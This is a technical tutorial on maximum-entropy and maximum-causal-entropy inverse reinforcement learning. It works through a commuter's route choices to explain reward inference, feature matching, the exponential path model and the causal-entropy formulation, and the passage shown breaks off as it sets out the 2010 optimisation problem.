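# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: how it works and what it assumes about choice

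## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, takes the reward function as given and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) credit the inverse problem's older name, inverse optimal control, to Kalman in 1964 and its present name to Russell in 1998.

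*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the maximum-entropy approach. By 2022, a later version, maximum causal entropy, had become the most popular formulation of the problem (Gleave and Toyer, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The approach assumes that the demonstrator, the person or agent being observed, is more likely to choose better options, according to a specific exponential formula, rather than certain to choose the best one. The inferred reward is only as trustworthy as this assumption.

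Driving is the field's standard example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and much else. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) doubted that they could write down the right weights for these factors, although both could drive. Replaying a recorded drive would not work either, because the traffic differs each time, but a reward function still applies in new traffic. Arora and Doshi (2021) propose learning a typical driver's preferences about safety and speed from recordings of cars on freeway entry ramps.

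A smaller case will do for the theory. A driver commutes from home to work and has four routes. An observer records ten trips.

| Route | Minutes | Turns | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| High street | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| River road | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| Back streets | 20 | 8 | 3 |

The driver took the river road once, even though it is slower than the high street and has more turns. A driver who dislikes both travel time and turns has no reason to take it.

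### Markov decision processes and value iteration

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task that involves successive choices. It consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a reward function r(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

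"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

In the commute, the states are home, a junction in town, and work. At home the driver can take the motorway straight to work or drive to the junction, which takes 8 minutes and one turn. At the junction she chooses between the high street, the river road and the back streets. Work is an absorbing state, which means the trip ends there and no further reward is added. Each action has only one possible outcome, so the process is deterministic. A level crossing that sometimes closes would make it stochastic. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh in the same way, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions.

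A policy π gives, for each state, a probability for each action. The return of a trip is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite when the task never ends. A commute ends, so γ can be 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

To find one, it helps to define Q\*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The best value available in a state, V\*(s), is the largest of its action values. The two definitions refer to each other:

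Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)

V\*(s) = maxₐ Q\*(s, a)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Value iteration solves these equations by guessing V everywhere, computing the right-hand sides, putting the results back in as the new guess, and repeating. When γ is below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most γ, so the guesses close in on the optimal values, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, identify as the only fixed point of the update. With γ equal to 1 that argument fails, but in the commute every trip ends within two steps, so two sweeps are enough.

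Suppose the reward is −1 for each minute and −2 for each turn. From the junction, the high street has 16 minutes and 3 turns left, for a total reward of −22. The total is −28 for the river road and −26 for the back streets. If all values start at zero, the first sweep sets the junction's value to −22. It sets home's value to −10, the reward for the drive to the junction, because it still uses the junction's initial value of zero. The second sweep corrects home's value to −10 − 22 = −32, since going through town is better than taking the motorway, which has value −34. A third sweep changes nothing. The optimal policy is to drive to the junction and take the high street. Because the second equation takes a maximum, the policy always chooses the best option, so the motorway gets probability zero although it is only 2 units worse.

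### Why the inverse problem is ill-posed

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of extracting the reward function of these processes from observed, optimal behaviour. They identified degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which gives every policy a return of zero and so makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's.

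Ruling out zero still leaves many possible rewards. Suppose a second driver takes the high street every day, and each turn is as bad for her as c extra minutes. Her total for the high street is 24 + 4c minutes, which is lower than the back streets' 20 + 8c when c is above 1 and lower than the motorway's 30 + 2c when c is below 3. A year of recorded commutes therefore cannot distinguish c = 1.1 from c = 2.9. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, crediting Russell, state more generally that the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour.

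Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer mention changes of scale and reward shaping (moving reward between earlier and later steps), neither of which ever alters the optimal policy. But the value of c can matter when circumstances change, and predicting what people do then was the reason for wanting a reward function. If the council closes the high street, a driver with c = 1.1 should switch to the back streets and one with c = 2.9 to the motorway. To choose among possible rewards, Ng and Russell used heuristics that favour the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which they could find efficiently by linear programming.

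The driver in the table raises the opposite difficulty. She used all four routes, so her trips can all be optimal only if the four routes tie. The motorway and the high street tie only if six minutes are as bad as two turns. The high street and the river road tie only if two extra minutes and two extra turns together carry no penalty. Both conditions hold only when the penalties per minute and per turn are zero. Requiring a reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal therefore leaves too many possible rewards for a perfectly consistent driver and only the useless zero reward for a slightly inconsistent one.

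### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng sidestepped the difficulty by giving up on recovering the reward. They assumed that the reward is linear in known features: r(s) = θ · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of measured quantities such as minutes and turns, and θ is an unknown list of weights. (Features of state and action together work equally well.) The feature expectations of a policy are the average totals of each feature along the paths that the policy produces, discounted if γ is below 1:

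μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because the reward is linear, the weights come out of the average, and the expected return of any policy is θ · μ(π). The feature expectations thus contain everything about a policy that matters for its return. Now let μ_E be the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose that a learner finds a policy π whose own feature expectations lie within a distance ε of them. The difference between the two returns is

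|θ · μ(π) − θ · μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds if the weights have length at most 1, which Abbeel and Ng assume. The bound on the weights matters only when the match is approximate, because with an exact match the difference is zero for any θ.

The ten trips average 24.2 minutes and 5.0 turns. Any policy with those averages has the same average penalty as the driver's own trips, which is 34.2 if a turn counts as two minutes and 49.2 if it counts as five. The learner can therefore match the driver's performance without knowing how much a turn counts. A policy that comes close to those averages also performs nearly as well. If a turn counts as two minutes, the weights on minutes and turns are −1 and −2, and the weight vector has length about 2.24. A policy that averages 24.5 minutes and 5.1 turns is about 0.32 away from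 the driver's averages. The inequality caps the loss at the product of these two lengths, roughly 0.71, and the actual loss is 0.5.

To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng alternate between two steps. They find the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy collected so far by the widest margin, then compute an optimal policy for those weights and add it to the collection. They stop when the widest margin falls below ε. For each trip, they then draw one of the collected policies at random, with probabilities that bring the mixture's feature expectations closest to μ_E. They prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds and that the number of demonstrations needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. That number also grows with the inverse square of ε(1 − γ), so long horizons and tight tolerances require many demonstrations.

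The guarantee is relative to the demonstrator's performance. Had the driver always taken the high street, her total would have been 32, counting each turn as two minutes, and a learner that matched her features would waste the same 2.2 that she did. The guarantee also covers only measured features. If the true reward includes a term that the features don't capture, the learner's loss can grow in proportion to that term's largest value. Abbeel and Ng call this graceful degradation, but the degradation is graceful only while that term is small. For example, the driver may have taken the river road for the view, and a policy could match her minutes and turns exactly but give her less of the view.

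### What matching leaves open

No single route averages 24.2 minutes and 5.0 turns, so no deterministic policy matches this driver. If the four routes are plotted by minutes and turns, they form the corners of a parallelogram, and the driver's average lies strictly inside it. For any nonzero weights, at least one corner therefore has a higher reward than her average. This means that a policy that reproduces her averages is suboptimal for every reward except the degenerate one, where all weights are zero. The same is usually true of imperfect demonstrators, which is why Ziebart and colleagues observe that matching them takes a mixture of policies.

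The mixture is not unique either. Each row below averages exactly 24.2 minutes and 5.0 turns.

| | Motorway | High street | River road | Back streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The observed driver | 20% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| First alternative | 30% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Second alternative | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Any of the three mixtures will do for a learner that only has to drive as well as the demonstrator, but they differ as predictions of her routes, with the river road's share ranging from zero to nearly a third of all trips. Ziebart and colleagues' main complaint about feature matching was that it supplied no rule for choosing among the mixtures.

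With four routes and one destination, the observer could sensibly copy the first row, since she has the counts. But on a network of 300,000 road segments, most possible paths never occur in the data, and the next trip may go somewhere new. Unlike raw route counts, average minutes and turns can pool information across trips that share no road.

Another line of work kept the demand for a single best policy and tried to make it tolerant of error. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, looked for weights under which each demonstrated path beats every alternative by a margin, with a larger margin for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. In symbols, for every alternative path y,

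θ · f(demonstrated) + ζ ≥ θ · f(y) + L(y)

where f totals the features along a path and L(y) is the loss, for instance the number of states on y that the demonstrator did not visit. The slack ζ permits violations at a price, and the method minimises that price plus a penalty on the size of the weights. This suits the problem they had in mind, a trainer who deliberately draws good paths for a mobile robot. In one of their experiments example paths that kept to the road, and others that avoided it, led the same planner to behave quite differently on a fresh part of the map.

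The commuter's trips do not fit the scheme. Her motorway trips require the penalty for a turn to exceed that for three minutes of travel, while her back-street trips require it to be less than that for one minute. Her river-road route scores worse than the high street under any positive penalties, and the gap grows as the penalties rise, so this trip pushes the weights towards zero. The slack allows a solution despite these contradictions, but the resulting weights are a compromise that does not describe how she chooses. Ziebart and colleagues identify this weakness in cases where no single reward makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They add that such cases are common, because demonstrators err and because a planner's model leaves out some of what they respond to. A maximum-margin model also identifies a best path but assigns no probabilities to the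 others, so it cannot represent the commuter taking the motorway one day in five.

### Shannon entropy

Choosing among the rows of the table takes some measure by which they differ, and the one that Ziebart and colleagues used is Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The quantity −log pᵢ is large for improbable outcomes and zero for certain ones, so one can read it as the surprise of seeing outcome i, and entropy as the average surprise.

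If a driver has only two routes and always uses the first, the entropy of her choice is 0, because an observer learns nothing from seeing which one she takes. If she uses each half the time, the entropy is log 2, the maximum for two outcomes, which is exactly 1 bit with base-2 logarithms or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If she uses one 90% of the time and the other 10%, the entropy is about 0.33 with natural logarithms. An observer can then usually predict her route, but the rare exception is quite surprising.

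The three distributions in the table have identical feature expectations, but their entropies are about 1.28, 1.09 and 0.90. The second and third have lower entropy because each gives one route zero probability, which the averages of 24.2 minutes and 5.0 turns do not require. Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among all those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations.

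## Maximum entropy over whole paths

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the rule of preferring the highest entropy in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), as a general way to assign probabilities from partial knowledge. The rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that agree with the available information. Jaynes described the result as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". If the only information is a list of possible outcomes, each outcome gets the same probability. Further information, such as an average, moves the probabilities away from equality only as far as needed to match it.

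Suppose a driver has three routes, which take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and her last twenty trips averaged 15 minutes. If p is the share of trips on the 30-minute route, the share on the 10-minute route must be 0.5 + p and the share on the 20-minute route must be 0.5 − 2p, so p can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25. The entropy is 0.69 when p is 0, peaks at about 0.90 when p is near 0.12, and falls to 0.56 when p is 0.25.

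Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, used counting to justify choosing the distribution with the highest entropy. Six combinations of trip times give an average of 15 minutes over twenty trips, and each combination can occur in a different number of orders.

| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trips | 10 trips | 0 trips | 184,756 |
| 11 | 8 | 1 | 1,511,640 |
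| 12 | 6 | 2 | 3,527,160 |
| 13 | 4 | 3 | 2,713,200 |
| 14 | 2 | 4 | 581,400 |
| 15 | 0 | 5 | 15,504 |

The split closest to the entropy peak, 12–6–2, can occur in about 230 times as many orders as 15–0–5. For M trips, the ratio between two splits with entropies H and H′ grows roughly as exp(M(H − H′)), so almost all long sequences with the right average have shares close to those at the peak. The count gives every sequence of trips equal weight, but a driver with habits may favor some sequences over others. Jaynes therefore claimed only that the maximum-entropy distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely if the constraints include everything that actually influences the outcome. Whether the principle implies anything about how a driver decides is a separate question for the theories of choice.

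### Deriving the exponential form

In a deterministic world the driver's choices alone fix her path, so a distribution over paths describes her behaviour completely. Let fᵢ be the list of feature totals on path i (its minutes and turns, say), pᵢ the path's probability, and μ_E the demonstrator's average totals, here taken over the recorded trips. The problem is to maximise

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

subject to Σ pᵢ fᵢ = μ_E and Σ pᵢ = 1.

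Lagrange's method handles the constraints by adding each one to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number. Write θ for the list of multipliers on the features, one per feature, and λ for the multiplier on the sum of the probabilities:

Λ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + θ · (Σ pᵢ fᵢ − μ_E) + λ(Σ pᵢ − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

−log pᵢ − 1 + θ · fᵢ + λ = 0

Solving for pᵢ gives

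pᵢ = exp(θ · fᵢ) exp(λ − 1)

The second factor is the same for every path, so it only scales the probabilities to make them sum to 1. Therefore

P(path i) = exp(θ · fᵢ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · fⱼ)

The sum Z(θ) runs over all paths, and physicists call it the partition function. Exponentials are positive, so no probability is negative. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so no other distribution that satisfies the constraints has entropy as high.

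The exponent θ · fᵢ has the same form as the linear reward that Abbeel and Ng assumed, so Ziebart and colleagues treat the multipliers as reward weights. In the resulting path model, a whole path has probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7.

The derivation used only averages and did not involve a reward. Gleave and Toyer, who derive the more general causal version, call the reward interpretation "(somewhat) justified" because the equations for the policy resemble those of ordinary planning.

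### Two worked examples

For the three routes, the probabilities are proportional to exp(10θ), exp(20θ) and exp(30θ). With x = exp(10θ), they stand in the ratio 1 : x : x², and the average has to satisfy

(10 + 20x + 30x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 15

This simplifies to 3x² + x − 1 = 0, whose positive root is 0.434. The weight is then θ = log(0.434)/10, or about −0.083 per minute. The table gives entropy in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

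| | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | Average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 15 | 0.90 |
| Alternative mixture | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 15 | 0.56 |

Each additional ten minutes multiplies a route's probability by 0.43. The weight is negative because the driver's average is below 20 minutes, the average for someone who picks routes at random. A driver who averaged exactly 20 minutes would get a weight of zero, and one who averaged 25 would get a weight of +0.083, as if she preferred longer drives.

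The commuter's four-route problem can be solved almost as quickly. The motorway and the back streets total 50 minutes and 10 turns, as do the high street and the river road. In an exponential model, the product of the probabilities must therefore be the same for both pairs. Only one mixture that averages 24.2 minutes and 5.0 turns meets this condition: 18% motorway, 42% high street, 12% river road and 28% back streets. Its entropy is 1.284, just above the 1.280 of her actual trips.

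The weights are about −0.26 per minute and −0.36 per turn, so a turn counts as much as 1.4 minutes. The river road keeps a 12% share even though the high street is better on both features, and the weights did not have to be zero to allow this. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, presents this as a general advantage over mixtures of optimal policies, because demonstrated behaviour always has a nonzero probability.

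The path probabilities also give a policy. From home, the commuter takes the motorway with probability 0.18 and drives to the junction with probability 0.82. At the junction, she chooses the high street with probability 0.42/0.82, or about 0.51, the back streets with 0.34 and the river road with 0.15.

### The same weights maximise the likelihood

A statistician could have started from the exponential formula and looked for the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. The average log-probability of the trips is

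L(θ) = θ · μ_E − log Z(θ)

To compare this with the entropy problem, put the exponential form back into Λ. The entropy of the model is log Z(θ) − θ · μ(θ), where μ(θ) is the model's own average of the features. The constraint term adds θ · μ(θ) − θ · μ_E, and the term with λ vanishes. What remains is

log Z(θ) − θ · μ_E = −L(θ)

By Lagrangian duality, the multipliers that solve the entropy problem are the ones that minimise this expression and therefore maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations.

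The gradient shows how the two problems meet. Differentiating log Z(θ) gives the average of the features under the model, so

∇L(θ) = μ_E − μ(θ)

This is the observed feature average minus the expected one. It is zero exactly when the two match, which is the constraint in the entropy problem.

At θ = 0, the three routes are equally probable, the model averages 20 minutes, and the gradient is 15 − 20 = −5, so the weight should fall. At θ = −0.2, the model averages 11.5 minutes and the gradient is +3.5, so the weight has fallen too far. The gradient is zero at θ = −0.083. The average log-likelihoods at these three weights are, in that order, −1.10, −1.14 and −0.90, and the last is the negative of the maximum entropy.

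Differentiating once more gives minus the covariance matrix of the feature totals. A variance is never negative, so L is concave and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum. The 2008 paper and *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) use the word "convex", but strictly, −L is convex.

Concavity does not always make the weights unique. If all four of the commuter's routes were 12 miles long, changing the weight on distance would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which would cancel. We could then learn nothing from her trips about how she feels about distance, although the route probabilities would still be unique. Snoswell and colleagues describe the resulting reward parameters as unique, but this is true only if no combination of features has the same total on every path.

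The likelihood also provides a justification for the principle that does not depend on counting sequences. Suppose an observer announces a probability for each route and incurs a loss of −log P for the route the driver actually takes. Under the exponential form, this loss equals log Z(θ) − θ · fᵢ, so its average depends only on the driver's average features. It is 0.90 for every driver who averages 15 minutes, whatever her actual mixture of routes. An observer who announced 0.75, 0 and 0.25 would incur an infinite loss the first time the driver took the middle route. More generally, as Gleave and Toyer note, the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the expected loss when an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data.

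### When the sum over paths fails to converge

With three or four routes, Z(θ) is a short sum. A real road network has loops, so the number of possible paths is infinite unless something limits their length.

Suppose that at every junction the driver can either leave for work or take one of two side streets, each of which leads to another junction of the same kind. There are 2ⁿ paths with n side streets. If each side street has a reward of −c, those paths together contribute (2e⁻ᶜ)ⁿ to the partition function. The sum over all n converges only if 2e⁻ᶜ is below 1, that is, if c exceeds log 2 (about 0.69). With c = 0.5, the sum diverges because the number of paths grows faster than their individual weights shrink. Ziebart and colleagues warn that the partition function can diverge even when all rewards are negative.

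They add that the entropy-maximising weights must lie in the convergent region if the demonstrations end after finitely many steps. In the example, the model's average number of side streets is about 2.8 at c = 1 and about 145 at c = 0.7, and it grows without limit as c falls towards log 2. Any finite observed average therefore corresponds to a value of c above log 2, though a gradient step that is too large can still land below it during fitting.

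A plain sum over paths does not generally converge for discounted problems with an infinite horizon, although Ziebart and colleagues also list these as safe. Discounting keeps the total penalty of a path below c/(1 − γ) however long the path is, so infinitely many paths each contribute at least exp(−c/(1 − γ)). Discounting the entropy of later actions as well restores convergence, and Gleave and Toyer do this in the causal version.

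A simpler remedy is to count fewer paths. Snoswell and colleagues cap path length. In their study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, Ziebart and colleagues counted only a fixed class of "reasonably good" paths, which sped up the computation and limited the number of cycles. Transport researchers face the same difficulty in their route models. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) say in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that improper looping needs attention on any network with cycles.

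### Noisy averages and regularisation

The constraints use the average of the recorded trips, which differs by chance from the driver's long-run average. In the three-route example, a single trip has a standard deviation of about 6.9 minutes, so the average of twenty trips has a standard error of about 1.6 minutes. An average of 13.4 minutes would have given a weight of −0.12, and an average of 16.6 minutes would have given −0.05. Chance can change the estimated dislike of driving by a factor of two.

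With many features, some average is likely to be off. If every feature total lies within a range of width R, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that at least one of K averages from m trips is wrong by ε or more:

2K exp(−2mε² / R²)

The number of trips needs to grow only with the logarithm of K to keep this chance fixed as features are added. Ziebart and colleagues cite this as an advantage over margin-based methods, whose analysis gives a linear dependence on K.

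Since the averages are uncertain, it makes little sense to match them exactly. Suppose that the model may miss the average of feature k by up to εₖ. Ziebart and colleagues credit Dudík and Schapire (2006) with showing that the relaxed entropy problem amounts to maximising

L(θ) − Σ εₖ |θₖ|

This penalty is called L1 regularisation. With a tolerance of 1.6 minutes, the highest-entropy distribution for the three routes averages 16.6 minutes, the permitted value closest to 20, and the weight shrinks from −0.083 to −0.053. With a tolerance of 5 minutes or more, picking routes at random is within the tolerance, so the weight is exactly zero. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead uses an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. It shrinks large weights the most and rarely makes a weight exactly zero.

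Regularisation is essential when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent. If the driver always takes the 10-minute route, the likelihood keeps rising as θ falls towards minus infinity and never reaches a maximum. Tolerating an error of 1.6 minutes gives a finite weight of about −0.19. The problem is harder for the second commuter, who always takes the high street. For any reward that makes the high street the single best route, scaling up both weights in proportion brings the probability of her trips as close to 1 as desired, so only the penalty gives a definite answer.

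### What "least committed" depends on

Two observers can both follow the principle and disagree, which Jaynes illustrated with Mr. A and Mr. B, who know different averages. In the commute example, suppose the first observer records only minutes and the second records both minutes and turns. The first finds a distribution with higher entropy, 1.36 against 1.28, because his data rule out fewer distributions. He expects the driver to make 5.4 turns per trip when she makes 5.0, and he puts the river road at 23% instead of 12%. His weight per minute is −0.06, less than a quarter the size of the second observer's −0.26. The fast routes have many turns, so when the model omits turns, her dislike of turning looks like a tolerance for slow driving.

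The choice of features is thus an assumption about what the driver responds to. A feature left out affects the probabilities only through its correlation with the others. The model gives an included feature a weight of zero only if the other features already predict its average.

Jaynes regarded failed predictions as useful for this reason. He recounts that around 1900, classical statistical mechanics consistently predicted more entropy than physical systems had, and the missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels. If the driver with three routes splits her trips 15–0–5, the averages and the fitted weight are the same as for a 12–6–2 split, so the model still predicts that she will take the middle route on 27% of her trips. If she still hasn't taken it after a few hundred trips, the observer should conclude that the route has some feature he has not measured,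 perhaps a toll.

The set of paths matters just as much. Suppose the average is still 15 minutes, but the observer doesn't know about the 30-minute route. The remaining two routes must then have probability one half each, so the weight per minute is zero and the driver appears indifferent to travel time. If the observer instead keeps the 30-minute route and adds a 40-minute one, the weight becomes −0.10. Tran and colleagues point out that analysts do not observe which paths a traveller considered, and that a generated set of alternatives can bias the inference unless the estimation corrects for how it was generated. The same concern applies to the 2020 driving model, which uses a limited number of generated trajectories to approximate the full sum over a continuous set.

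Even with the features and the paths settled, entropy treats each path as one equal unit. Snoswell and colleagues make this visible by rewriting the problem as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, from a reference distribution q:

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The solution is P(path i) = qᵢ exp(θ · fᵢ) / Z(θ), where each term of the sum Z(θ) is also multiplied by qᵢ. If q is uniform, this is the maximum-entropy solution. A related method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, takes q from a baseline policy. For the commuter, the baseline could be a driver who chooses at random at each point. She takes the motorway half the time, and otherwise drives to the junction and picks one of its three routes with equal probability. The table shows the three fits to the same ten trips.

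| Features | Reference | Motorway | High street | River road | Back streets | Weight per minute | Weight per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes, turns | All paths equal | 18% | 42% | 12% | 28% | −0.26 | −0.36 |
| Minutes only | All paths equal | 18% | 26% | 23% | 33% | −0.06 | none |
| Minutes, turns | Random choice at each point | 23% | 37% | 7% | 33% | −0.41 | −0.43 |

The first and third rows match the same average minutes and turns, but a turn is as bad as 1.4 minutes of driving in the first and 1.1 in the third. The third figure is lower because the reference driver already takes the motorway half the time, so the commuter's low share of motorway trips is stronger evidence that she dislikes long journeys.

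## Causal entropy: acting without knowledge of the future

The derivation of the path model required that the driver's choices alone determine her path. This is no longer true if she may meet a closed level crossing, because her path then depends partly on luck. Suppose she can get to work over a bridge or across a railway. The bridge always has reward 0. The crossing has reward +3 if the barrier is up and −3 if it is down, each with probability one half, and she cannot see the barrier until she has committed to that road. Both roads have an average reward of 0, so a driver who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either.

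### Random transitions in the path model

When Ziebart and colleagues introduced the path model in 2008, they dealt with chance by treating it as settled in advance. An outcome sample o specifies the next state for every action in every state. Once o is fixed, the process is deterministic, and the exponential formula applies to the paths that are compatible with o. Averaging over the samples gives

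P(path) = Σ P(o) exp(θ · f) / Z(θ, o)

where the sum runs over the samples compatible with the path. The number of samples multiplies with every action whose outcome is uncertain, so this sum is generally intractable. Ziebart and colleagues therefore made two assumptions: that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, and that the normalising sum Z(θ, o) is the same for every o. The formula then becomes

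P(path) ≈ exp(θ · f) × (product of the path's transition probabilities) / Z(θ)

The railway example violates the second assumption badly. The normalising sum is 1 + e³, or about 21.1, when the barrier is up and 1 + e⁻³, or about 1.05, when it is down. The approximation gives the bridge weight 1, the crossing with the barrier up weight ½e³ ≈ 10.04, and the crossing with the barrier down weight ½e⁻³ ≈ 0.02. The driver therefore takes the crossing with probability 10.07/11.07, or about 0.91, even though the crossing is no better on average than the bridge.

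The error arises because the approximation exponentiates the rewards before averaging them. It weights each action by what Ziebart and colleagues call the "expected exponentiated rewards" of the paths that begin with it. The exponential grows so steeply that the gain of 3 counts for far more than the loss of 3, and the crossing gets the same weight as a certain reward of log 10.07, or 2.31. Averaging the rewards before exponentiating gives both roads a weight of 1, so the driver takes each half the time. The causal-entropy model, which Ziebart and two of his co-authors published in 2010, averages the rewards first.

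The two orders nearly agree when the possible rewards are close together. With rewards of +0.5 and −0.5, the approximation gives the crossing a probability of 0.53, and with +1 and −1 it gives 0.61. But the approximation barely responds to large losses. If a lowered barrier had reward −100 instead of −3, the crossing's average reward would be −48.5, and the approximation would still give it a probability of 0.91.

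Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, criticised the earlier approach on these grounds, pointing out that it in effect lets the agent choose the next state in exchange for a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that state's probability. At even odds, the driver can choose to have the barrier up for a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, which leaves 2.31 of the reward of 3. Gleave and Toyer give a similar example, in which an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a long safe path or by a shortcut that leads half the time to a state worth −100. If the discount factor is small enough to make the long path unattractive, the earlier approach predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return.

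The approximation also predicts outcomes that no choice of roads could produce. It puts 90.7% of all trips on the crossing with the barrier up and 0.2% on the crossing with the barrier down, but the barrier is up only half the time. The 2008 algorithm hides part of this problem. It takes the action probabilities from the approximation but uses the true odds to predict where those actions lead, so its predictions have the barrier up half the time, but the driver still takes the crossing on 91% of her trips.

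The approximation can also distort inferred rewards. Suppose the +3 and −3 are minutes saved and lost, and the observer wants to infer the driver's weight per minute. If her savings and losses cancel out, the only weight that fits the approximation's path probabilities is zero, since any other weight predicts that she gains or loses minutes on average. She would appear not to care about time. Under the causal-entropy model, every weight predicts that she takes the crossing half the time, so these trips leave the weight undetermined. This is sensible because both roads take equally long on average. Real drivers may like or dislike risk, but a model shouldn't automatically infer either preference from the value they put on time.

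The approximation is the relative-entropy solution whose reference distribution is the product of the transition probabilities. Minimising the divergence from that reference can shift the odds of the barrier as freely as it shifts the driver's choices. Ziebart and colleagues called their 2008 treatment approximate in *Human Behavior Modeling*, published the following year. They kept the same reference but gave a new recursion that averages over the next states inside the exponential. (The printed formula lacks a logarithm in the exponent.) The 2010 paper then built the restriction on what the driver can influence and know into the definition of entropy.

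### Causally conditioned probability

The exact 2008 formula, before the two assumptions, gives the crossing an overall probability of 0.5. But it has the driver take the crossing with probability 0.95 on days when the barrier will be up and 0.05 on days when it will be down, as if she knew in advance.

Ordinary conditional probability allows this. Let S₁, …, S_T be the states and A₁, …, A_T the actions. The probability of the actions given the states is a product over time steps of

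P(Aₜ | S₁, …, S_T, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

in which each action may depend on every state, including those that come later. The causally conditioned probability replaces each factor by

P(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

so that an action can depend only on the states reached so far. Its symbol is P(A‖S), with a double bar. Ziebart and colleagues took the notation from Kramer's 1998 work on communication channels with feedback, where a transmitter likewise cannot use signals that have yet to arrive.

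The joint probability of states and actions then splits into two parts:

P(A, S) = P(A‖S) × P(S‖A)

The first part is the driver's policy. The second contains the transition probabilities, where each state depends only on earlier states and actions. The causal entropy is the average surprise of the first part alone:

H(A‖S) = E[−log P(A‖S)] = Σ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

Causal entropy is never smaller than the ordinary conditional entropy, because extra information about the future can only reduce uncertainty. In the four-route commute, the fitted model has a causal entropy of 1.28 and an ordinary conditional entropy of 0.81. The second is lower because the full sequence of states shows whether the driver passed through the junction, and therefore whether she took the motorway, which leaves only her choice at the junction uncertain. Maximising the ordinary conditional entropy would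 reward the driver for choices that later states do not reveal, which has nothing to do with how uncertain her behaviour is when she acts.

The Shannon entropy of the whole path has a different defect. Gleave and Toyer split it into the causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. In the railway example, the barrier adds log 2 to the path entropy every time the driver takes the crossing. The path entropy is highest when she takes the crossing two thirds of the time, which makes the three possible paths equally likely. The causal entropy excludes the barrier's contribution and is highest when she takes the crossing half the time.

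| | Bridge | Crossing, barrier up | Crossing, barrier down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 formula before the two assumptions | 50% | 47.6% | 2.4% |
| 2008 approximation | 9.0% | 90.7% | 0.2% |
| Highest Shannon entropy over paths | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Causal-entropy model | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Only the last two rows respect the barrier's even odds.

### The 2010 optimisation problem

Ziebart and colleagues take the transition probabilities as given and look for the policy that solves

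maximise H(A‖S)

subject to E[F(S, A)] = μ_E, with the action probabilities summing to 1 after every history.

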